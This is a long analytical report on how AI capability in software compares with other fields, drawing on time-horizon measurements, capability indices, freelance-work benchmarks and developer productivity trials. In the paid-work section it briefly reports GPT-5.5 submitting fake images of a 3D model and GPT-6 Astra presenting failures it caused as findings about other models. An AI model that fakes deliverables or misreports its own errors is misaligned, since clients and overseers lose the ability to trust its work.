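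The domain-specific indices also can't show whether models as a group are improving faster at software than at mathematics, because Epoch AI scales SWE-ECI and Math-ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If every model became much better at code, the index would mostly rate the coding benchmarks as easier. Claude's high SWE-ECI means it is better at software than other models with similar general scores, which would be true even if every model were worse at software than people are.

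A high general score doesn't guarantee human-level work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

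## How AI compares with people in software and in other domains

Human performance is a firmer basis for comparing fields, as long as the measure of difficulty means roughly the same thing in each. The best-known such measure is how long a task takes a skilled person.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR, which developed the method, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. The model then attempts the same tasks several times each, and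 METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and *h* is the model's horizon. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. The term log₂(*h*/*t*) is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6 for its software and research tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

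METR's 2025 horizons were about 100 minutes for software and about 2 minutes for operating a computer through its screen. The table shows the calculated chance of success on a 16-minute task in each field, assuming *β* is 0.6 in both.

| | Software | Screen use |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 100 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Doublings by which the horizon exceeds the task | 2.64 | −3 |
| Log-odds of success | 1.59 | −1.8 |
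| Chance of success | 83% | 14% |

Most employers want better odds than 50%. An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39, which requires halving the task length 2.3 times, so a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. At 99%, the formula gives about 30 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

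The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each project, as a freelancer would be. An engineer who already knows the code would often be faster, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that engineer does in two hours.

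### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from several fields. Many of them publish only an overall score, so for those METR assumed that *β* was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score, given how long the tasks take people.

| Field | Horizon | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, contest mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
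| Screen use | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

Software did not stand out from mathematics and science, though it should have if being a program gave an AI a special advantage at programming. METR's own software tasks were in the middle of the group, and the fastest growth was on a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest.

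The comparison between software and mathematics is rough, though, because METR obtained the human times in different ways. It paid people to attempt most of its software tasks. For AIME, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how contestants should divide the 180 minutes among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Kwa based the estimates on someone who would score about 10, roughly among the top 250 in the country. Top scorers would need less time, so using them instead would have shortened the mathematics horizon.

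Screen use is a better test of the substrate argument, because it adds vision and mouse movements to work that is otherwise digital. OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of screen use, reported that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text, so working in text on a computer was not enough to make the models good at a task. Lack of practice is a more likely explanation. Screen use was about two years behind software but improving about as fast.

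Tesla's driving software is a separate system from any language model. Its slow progress suggests that developers find it harder to improve AI at driving than at programming, but it is not evidence of a single model's strengths and weaknesses.

In some fields task length hardly predicts difficulty, so a time horizon means little. A long video, for example, can come with a very easy question. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. A similar problem arises in software when researchers measure tasks by price instead of time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

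### Horizons in 2026

Software horizons have grown quickly since then. The table's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
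|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The models went from 100 minutes to a 40-hour week, or 4.6 doublings, in under two years. Faisal puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. They are unreliable because the formula predicts similar success rates on shorter tasks for models with very different horizons. With *β* at 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon should solve 80% of eight-hour tasks, and a model with an 80-hour horizon should solve 88%. On ten such tasks, the two models would differ by about one task, and a single faulty test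 could hide that difference.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore used a larger set of tasks for their November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended. Estimated times are less reliable than measured ones, but paying professionals to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive. METR also compares models without giving a horizon. In a pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with automatic checks. It based this judgment mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic.

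Screen use has improved too, although the newer results are success rates and can't be compared directly with the 2025 horizons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI promotes Astra for filling in forms, updating customer records and checking websites, so the company now has a commercial reason to train this skill. The gains fit the investment explanation, under which screen use should improve quickly once developers invest in it.

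### People and models on four scales

Time horizons place people on the scale only indirectly, through how long they take to complete tasks. A September 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index instead treats nine groups of people, ranging from average people to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models.

One scale could not hold both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. The extended index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and its expected score is

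score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + e^(−(*S* − *d*)))

where *S* is the weighted sum of the four abilities, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *g* is the score from guessing. On an exam with four options, *g* is 0.25, so a test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly match the difficulty should score 62.5%. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not settle on an answer.

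The researchers named the four scales after looking at which benchmarks depended most on each.

| Scale | Some of the benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, which are abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and physics questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
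| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but the models tested were from mid-2024 or earlier |

Models were furthest ahead of people in science, not on the scale that includes software repairs. On a set of chemistry questions, experts averaged 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The researchers caution that such questions test recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research. The index also doesn't measure software separately, because it puts SWE-Bench Pro on the same scale as freelance projects in fields such as graphic design.

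The evidence behind the index is thin. The average test-taker had results on about six benchmarks, and 94% of the possible scores were missing. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of scales. The researchers got a consistent set by requiring experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assuming that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the models were about to overtake every group on the agentic scale but were still below average people in fluid intelligence. Only a handful of measurements support the human positions on the agentic scale, which is the scale that matters most for software.

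If recent trends continue, models will reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and surpass committees of experts on the agentic scale by mid-2027, according to the six other runs. The fluid-intelligence forecast may already be too slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, considers this equal to human performance. ARC-AGI-3 was not one of the tests that defined the fluid-intelligence scale, but it belongs to the same series.

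### Paid work

Exams and puzzles leave out much of what employers pay for. OpenAI's GDPval instead draws its tasks from occupations in large sectors of the American economy. Professionals then compare a model's work with a person's. If the person's work is worse, the model can win even when its own work needs correcting.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the one the freelancer delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged acceptable.

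The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate is probably higher now.

The rise came from changes in the testing setup as well as better models. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the instructions and sending the work back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. American export controls interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, but it would have come first with 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

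These rates are far below what software horizons would suggest. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and with *β* at 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete a software task of that length 57% of the time. 新智元 reports that length is linked to difficulty in programming but not across the index's more varied projects. An agent that can do a day's programming may still be unable to produce an acceptable animation, however much time it has.

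AI reviewers could not replace the human ones because they overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Programmers can often detect a broken program in seconds by running tests, but design work has few checks that quick.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the work of their own organisation, Epoch AI. Six models attempted 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart describe as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting on average 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A task is ready to automate when a model meets 100% of them, so Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work. In the November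 round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong again found that no model met the employee standard.

The Epoch AI tests apply one employer's standard to several kinds of work, which makes them useful for comparing domains. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at design and tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after being given many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a worse mistake in a pilot experiment. It capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

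These results support the view that AI is better at software than at much other office work. They don't show that software itself is the reason, because the coding tasks were also more clearly defined. The mistake in the pilot experiment happened in technical work about AI systems, a subject on which a model should do well if the substrate argument is right.

More favourable assessments use a lower standard. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concludes that Fable 5.2 almost meets the standard of being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. That standard excludes most whole jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. Mollick still finds important areas where the model is well behind people, but says simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem.

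### Mathematical proofs

In mathematics, AI has done things that no person had managed, including two proofs reported in November 2026. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, describes an OpenAI system's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system from PSI, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum speedups by its third day.

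AI has clearly produced exceptional results outside software too. The proofs can't be placed on METR's scale, which measures tasks by how long they take people, because no person has found these proofs. They also show what AI can achieve at its best but not how reliably it does so, since failed attempts at famous problems seldom make the news.

Part of this success may depend on programming skill, because a proof in Lean is a kind of code. But GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a score OpenAI describes as the tier's ceiling. Models can therefore reach the top of a very difficult mathematics test without having to write their answers as programs. Answers to such questions are easy to check, as is much of programming.

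### How the choice of tests changes the picture

AI tends to be easy to train in fields where benchmarks are easy to build. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and grade, so developers can use reinforcement learning to improve their models' performance on them. Researchers may also prefer to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, since a benchmark on which every model scores zero for years is of little use. Both tendencies make AI look more capable overall than it is and hide the fields where it is weakest.

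Removing easy tasks from a benchmark can make AI look weaker. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Suppose a model scores 100% on one task and 60% on nine others. Its average is 64%, but dropping the first task lowers it to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. A benchmark that keeps replacing solved tasks can therefore keep showing a gap between AI and people while AI takes over more of the work.

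Benchmark designers also have to decide how much each field should count. Kan and colleagues object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few places. Their own benchmark, GDPx, deliberately leaves out government and real estate and covers 11 fields, including software engineering, cybersecurity, chip design, hardware design, AI alignment and AI self-improvement. This selection suits tracking the most valuable uses of frontier models, but more than half of the fields are about computing, so an average over them is a much weaker measure of how AI compares with the workforce as a whole.

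The choice of people to compare AI with matters just as much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the four-scale index puts skilled generalists at 22%, experts at 81.2% and the best model at 94.6%. The model therefore leads the generalists by 73 points and the experts by 13. The difference would be even bigger in programming, because most people can't program at all. Comparing AI with the average person makes it look exceptional in every specialised field, including software. Finding out whether software is special requires comparing AI with specialists in each field.

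The sizes of the leads are hard to compare. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. This applies to time horizons as well as percentage points, since doubling the horizon from one hour to two may be a very different improvement from doubling it from 20 hours to 40. The order of fields is more certain when the differences are very large, as in 2025, when screen use was 40 to 100 times behind software.

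According to METR, management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but the benchmarks it compared test hardly any of the main skills either job requires.

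## Which parts of software engineering AI does well and badly

AI systems do some parts of software engineering much better than others, although comparisons between fields usually treat it as a single skill. Three features of a task matter most: how completely someone has specified the result, how much unwritten context the work requires, and how soon mistakes show. The table sorts seven common tasks by these features, roughly from the most to the least favourable for AI.

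| Task | What specifies the result | Unwritten context | When mistakes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program to another language | The old program | Little | Within minutes, when the outputs differ |
| Fixing a bug that has a failing test | The bug report and the test | Some | Within minutes |
| Building a small new program | A short description that the user can revise | Little | When the user tries it |
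| Changing a large, old codebase | A request that leaves much unsaid | A great deal | Minutes to months later |
| Reviewing someone else's code | General standards and local habits | A great deal | When a missed fault causes trouble |
| Designing a system | Goals that may conflict | A great deal | Often months later, when the system has to change |
| Maintaining software for years | Needs that nobody has foreseen yet | A great deal | Months or years later |

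*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 123 sources on AI-assisted programming and concludes that "the decisive variable is not difficulty but verifiability". Verifiability here means whether the specification is complete enough to check the result against. Verifier's law is a similar claim about training.

Difficulty and verifiability are hard to separate, because people also find well-specified tasks easier. The best evidence comes from tasks that are hard but checkable, or easy but uncheckable. AI has translated a million lines of code, which is a huge job but easy to check. Describing what a function does is a small job, but a computer can't run the description to test whether it is true. Michels and colleagues cite a study in which about a fifth of the code comments written by early frontier models contained false statements, and the standard automatic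 measures of text quality missed them. The models in that study are much older than those that did the translation, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

### Porting, bug fixing and new programs

Programmers porting a program can give the old and new versions the same input and treat any difference in output as an error. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Paul Dix on a port in which AI wrote a million lines and refined them over a couple of months. The result now runs on millions of developers' machines. Some people consider this less impressive because the old program was available for comparison. Dix replies that AI can produce highly complex software wherever people can build a system to verify it. However, building such a system for new software means deciding what the software should do, which the old program's developers had already done.

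AI has become much better at fixing bugs when tests can check the fix. According to Epoch AI, each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes with one set of tests to check that the bug is gone and another to check that everything else still works. GPT-4 solved 1.74% of the original, larger SWE-bench in October 2023, and Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0% of the Verified version in June 2026. Fable 5's reported score on the harder SWE-Bench Pro was 80.0%. Some of the success on the Verified version comes from memorization, since OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a problem description.

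New programs have no old code to break and few local conventions to learn, but some parts are still easier for AI to write than others. In *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, Jackson (2026), a computer scientist at MIT, describes building a standard test application out of independent parts, such as logging in, posting and tagging. A language model wrote each part in one attempt but needed several rounds to write the rules connecting them. Jackson attributes this to familiarity, since thousands of programs have a login system, while the connecting rules are specific to one application.

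### Passing the tests and getting accepted

Tests can miss much of what matters to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. To measure how much, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written repairs as they would in real life. METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent judgement. A model whose repairs they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

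Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests. Some repairs only violated the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the bug at all. These were small changes, since the human repairs averaged about 17 lines.

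The comparison was not entirely fair to the models. They had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

Tests can also be too strict. Michels and colleagues report that OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 could not solve consistently, and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI says programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution can fail.

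A model can also get better at this kind of repair without becoming a better programmer in general. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested models that other teams had trained on records of agents fixing SWE-bench-style bugs. They used three different tasks in Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified: writing a function from its description, finishing a half-written one, and repairing a broken one from an error report. The extra training brought little or no gain on these tasks. They then trained models on each task separately, and that didn't improve performance on the other two either.

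Their models were fairly small and had to answer without tools, so the tests would not measure any improvement in how an agent explores a project. In Surge AI's experiment, training on 1,700 varied coding tasks improved results on six outside benchmarks, which suggests that broader training transfers better.

### Reviewing code

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on seven kinds of programming task. The table compares GPT-5 with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models tested.

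| Task | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising code | 98.4% | 64.2% |
| Translating between Python and Java | 97.9% | 49.6% |
| Writing code | 89.9% | 31.8% |
| Reviewing code | 26.9% | 30.2% |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the 26 models on review, but every model scored between 26.9% and 31.7%, so the test barely distinguishes between models that differ greatly at everything else. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the reviews on a five-point scale. The low scores are therefore better evidence that reviews are hard to grade than that GPT-5 was bad at writing them.

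Newer evidence from real projects suggests that AI reviewers can find faults people have missed, but that someone who knows the project still has to work out which ones are real. Michels and colleagues cite Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used data-transfer program curl. He reported in February 2026 that the project had fixed more than a hundred problems found by AI tools, including some that conventional tools could not look for. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model flagged five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but the maintainers agreed with only one.

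### Trials of developer productivity

If AI does best on well-specified new code, it should help developers most with that code and least in old projects. The early trials fit this pattern. In GitHub's own experiment, 95 developers built a small web server, and those with its Copilot tool finished 55% faster. In a later field experiment at three organisations, developers with AI completed 26% more tasks per week.

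In METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. One developer, whose comments Jackson reproduces, said that on a large reorganisation of code the AI "introduced as many errors as it fixed".

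Michels and colleagues suspect that AI speeds up work on new code, but that in mature projects it helps less or even slows developers down. Nobody has designed a study to test this. The trials also used different models, developers and measures of output, any of which could explain some of the disagreement.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) followed 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks.

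| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Michels and colleagues describe the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, but they seem to have misread the sign. The effect is similar in size but now runs in the opposite direction.

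METR considers even the new figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

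These problems probably hide some of AI's benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers mostly held back tasks of that kind, the true average speedup is higher than measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

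### Lines of code, speed and value

Companies more often publish how much of their code AI writes. The 90% figure for Anthropic covers code contributions in September. Europa Press reports that it comes from an amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the company's planned sale of shares to the public. Claude's share was in the low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, which engineers then approve.

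The percentage of code that AI writes depends on which code a company counts. An earlier estimate in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* was that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase, but closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts. Adoption outside the AI companies is also growing. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

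Neither the amount of code written nor the time saved measures productivity. Suppose an engineer used to spend an eight-hour day writing a 100-line program that produces a weekly report, and an AI now writes a 300-line version in an hour. The AI produces three times as much code in an eighth of the time, but the report still has no value if nobody reads it.

Such measures can diverge widely, as they did at Anthropic. The company said that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but, The Decoder reports, it called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output. For the third quarter, Anthropic put daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two quarterly figures measure the same thing, code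 per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter, and its value is unlikely to have grown as much.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a standard economic formula to estimate what the eightfold increase is worth:

increase in value = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the factor by which code output increased, and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If *β* is one half and their other work has not changed, eight times as much code makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. In this formula, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. If each piece of code instead required a fixed amount of other work, total code could at most have doubled, even if writing it took no time.

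The estimate assumes that AI-written code is worth as much per line as human-written code. But in METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and an increase in value of about 2.1 times. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable guess, though others at METR disagree.

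### One feature from request to upkeep

Suppose customers of an online music lesson company ask for a way to pause their subscriptions. Someone first has to decide whether payments stop immediately or at the end of the month, and whether a student keeps a weekly slot with a popular teacher. An AI can list these questions and quickly build a version for customers to try, but the answers depend on what the company owes its teachers and how much money it is willing to lose.

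The next step is to design how the program records a pause. It could mark a subscription as "paused" or store the dates of every pause. Both would work at release, but only the stored dates would let the company later work out how many lessons each customer had missed. An AI can explain this trade-off if asked, but it gets no error message for choosing the option that causes trouble a year later.

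AI does best once the company has written down its decisions. An agent can add the button, change the database and update the billing code, running the program after each step. It can also write tests and repair those that don't run. But Michels and colleagues report that AI-written tests are worse than human ones at catching faults. For example, the agent might test that a paused customer isn't charged, but miss the case where someone pauses while a payment is going through. When Meta used language models to improve its tests in 2024, only 11.5% of the groups of tests it targeted measurably improved.

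A reviewer who then reads the change may remember that the finance department treats any customer who misses a payment as having cancelled, a rule that appears nowhere in the code. This knowledge is hard to give an AI because nobody has written it down. Human review can also become the bottleneck when AI writes more code. Michels and colleagues cite records from 22,000 developers in which individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change grew several times faster.

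If the company's payment provider changes its request format after the feature is released, an agent can update the code and check that payments still go through. It is less likely to notice, without being asked, that three later features have each copied the rules for pausing. In code analysed by the company GitClear, the share of changes that reorganise existing code fell from 25% to 10% over several years, while duplication rose. AI use grew over the same period, though that doesn't prove it was the cause. Models can do this kind of tidying when asked. One developer in the review used AI agents to finish in about five hours a reorganisation that would otherwise have taken months.

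## Why machine-learning engineering may differ from other software work

Most programs show their faults when someone runs them. A training program is meant to produce a better model than the last one, but it can run without errors whether or not it does. ML engineering could therefore be harder for AI than ordinary programming. It could also be easier, since much of it consists of raising a single score.

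Suppose a team wonders whether removing near-identical web pages from its training data would improve its next model. The table shows that idea at each of six steps of AI R&D.

| Step | In this example | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Picking duplicate pages over a dozen other ideas | Perhaps never, if nobody tests the other ideas |
| Designing the experiment | Training two copies of a small model, one on each version of the data | When someone notices that the comparison was unfair |
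| Writing the code | A program that finds and removes near-identical pages | Within minutes, if a test covers it |
| Running it | Keeping both training runs going on a cluster of chips | At once if a run crashes, much later if the model only learns badly |
| Reading the results | Judging whether 61.2% against 60.9% is a real difference | After repeated runs |
| Deciding what to do next | Trying the idea on a larger model, repeating the test or dropping it | After the next experiment, which may cost far more |

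Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, into over sixty tasks. Running things, for example, includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters healthy and keeping public services stable. Epoch AI split a task when AI might automate its parts at very different times. It took extra care with tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

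### Short programs and a single score

ML work suits an AI agent in many ways. A program that trains a small model may be only a few hundred lines long, so the agent doesn't have to learn the unwritten conventions of an old codebase. Researchers have published thousands of papers on training models, often with the code. The work often has a single score to improve, such as how well the model predicts text it has never seen. An agent can also spend all night testing small variations, when a person would give up after a few.

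Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

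The result is strong evidence that AI overtook people at this task within a year, but it doesn't make the model 13 times as good as a person, since a researcher might get much further in a month. The reason for AI's success may have little to do with machine learning. Programmers speed up all kinds of software, and they can measure the improvement by timing the program, without checking whether the trained model is any better.

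### What an answer costs

An agent can run a 30-second test suite 960 times in sequence in eight hours, which gives it hundreds of chances to correct its program. If it has to train a model for eight hours instead, it gets only one final score in that time, and the score depends partly on chance.

The luck comes from random choices, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same program gives slightly different scores with different seeds. To tell a real improvement from a lucky run, researchers can train each version several times with different seeds and compare the averages. The number of runs they need for each version is roughly

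*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the true improvement divided by the standard deviation of the scores between seeds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two versions are equally good (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement (80% power). If the standard deviation is 0.4 points and the change adds 0.2 points, *d* is 0.5 and *n* is about 63.

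| True improvement, in standard deviations | Runs per version | Time for both versions, one eight-hour run after another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 11 days |
| 0.5 | 63 | 42 days |
| 0.25 | 252 | 168 days |

A team with enough chips can do all the runs at once, but it still has to pay for them. Large improvements are cheap to detect, but detecting an improvement half as large costs four times as much, so the problem is worst for the many small changes that together make a model better.

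Trying many changes can even mislead an agent. Suppose it tests 20 changes that have no effect, training one model with each, and keeps the best. On average, the winner will score almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true mean by luck alone. Running the winner again with new seeds would expose the mistake, but an agent optimizing only for a higher score has no reason to do so. Ordinary software tests seldom cause this problem, because a broken function usually fails the same test every time.

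Researchers keep costs down by experimenting on small models, as the Olmo team did when it chose its mixture of training data, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Adding agents also has limits. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them in parallel, while a one-hour bug hunt is nearly impossible to divide. A series of experiments can be similarly hard to divide, even when it lasts for months, because the result of one experiment determines which should come next.

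Teaching ML research by reinforcement learning also takes a lot of machine time because runs are slow. If each attempt at a task includes an eight-hour run, a group of eight attempts takes 64 hours of machine time.

### Secret methods and unrecorded choices

Leading companies keep their newest methods private, and they guard even indirect evidence of them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A model trained on public text will therefore learn more about older methods than about the newest ones. A company could solve this for its own models by training them on its internal code and experiment records, so secrecy is a bigger handicap for models trained elsewhere.

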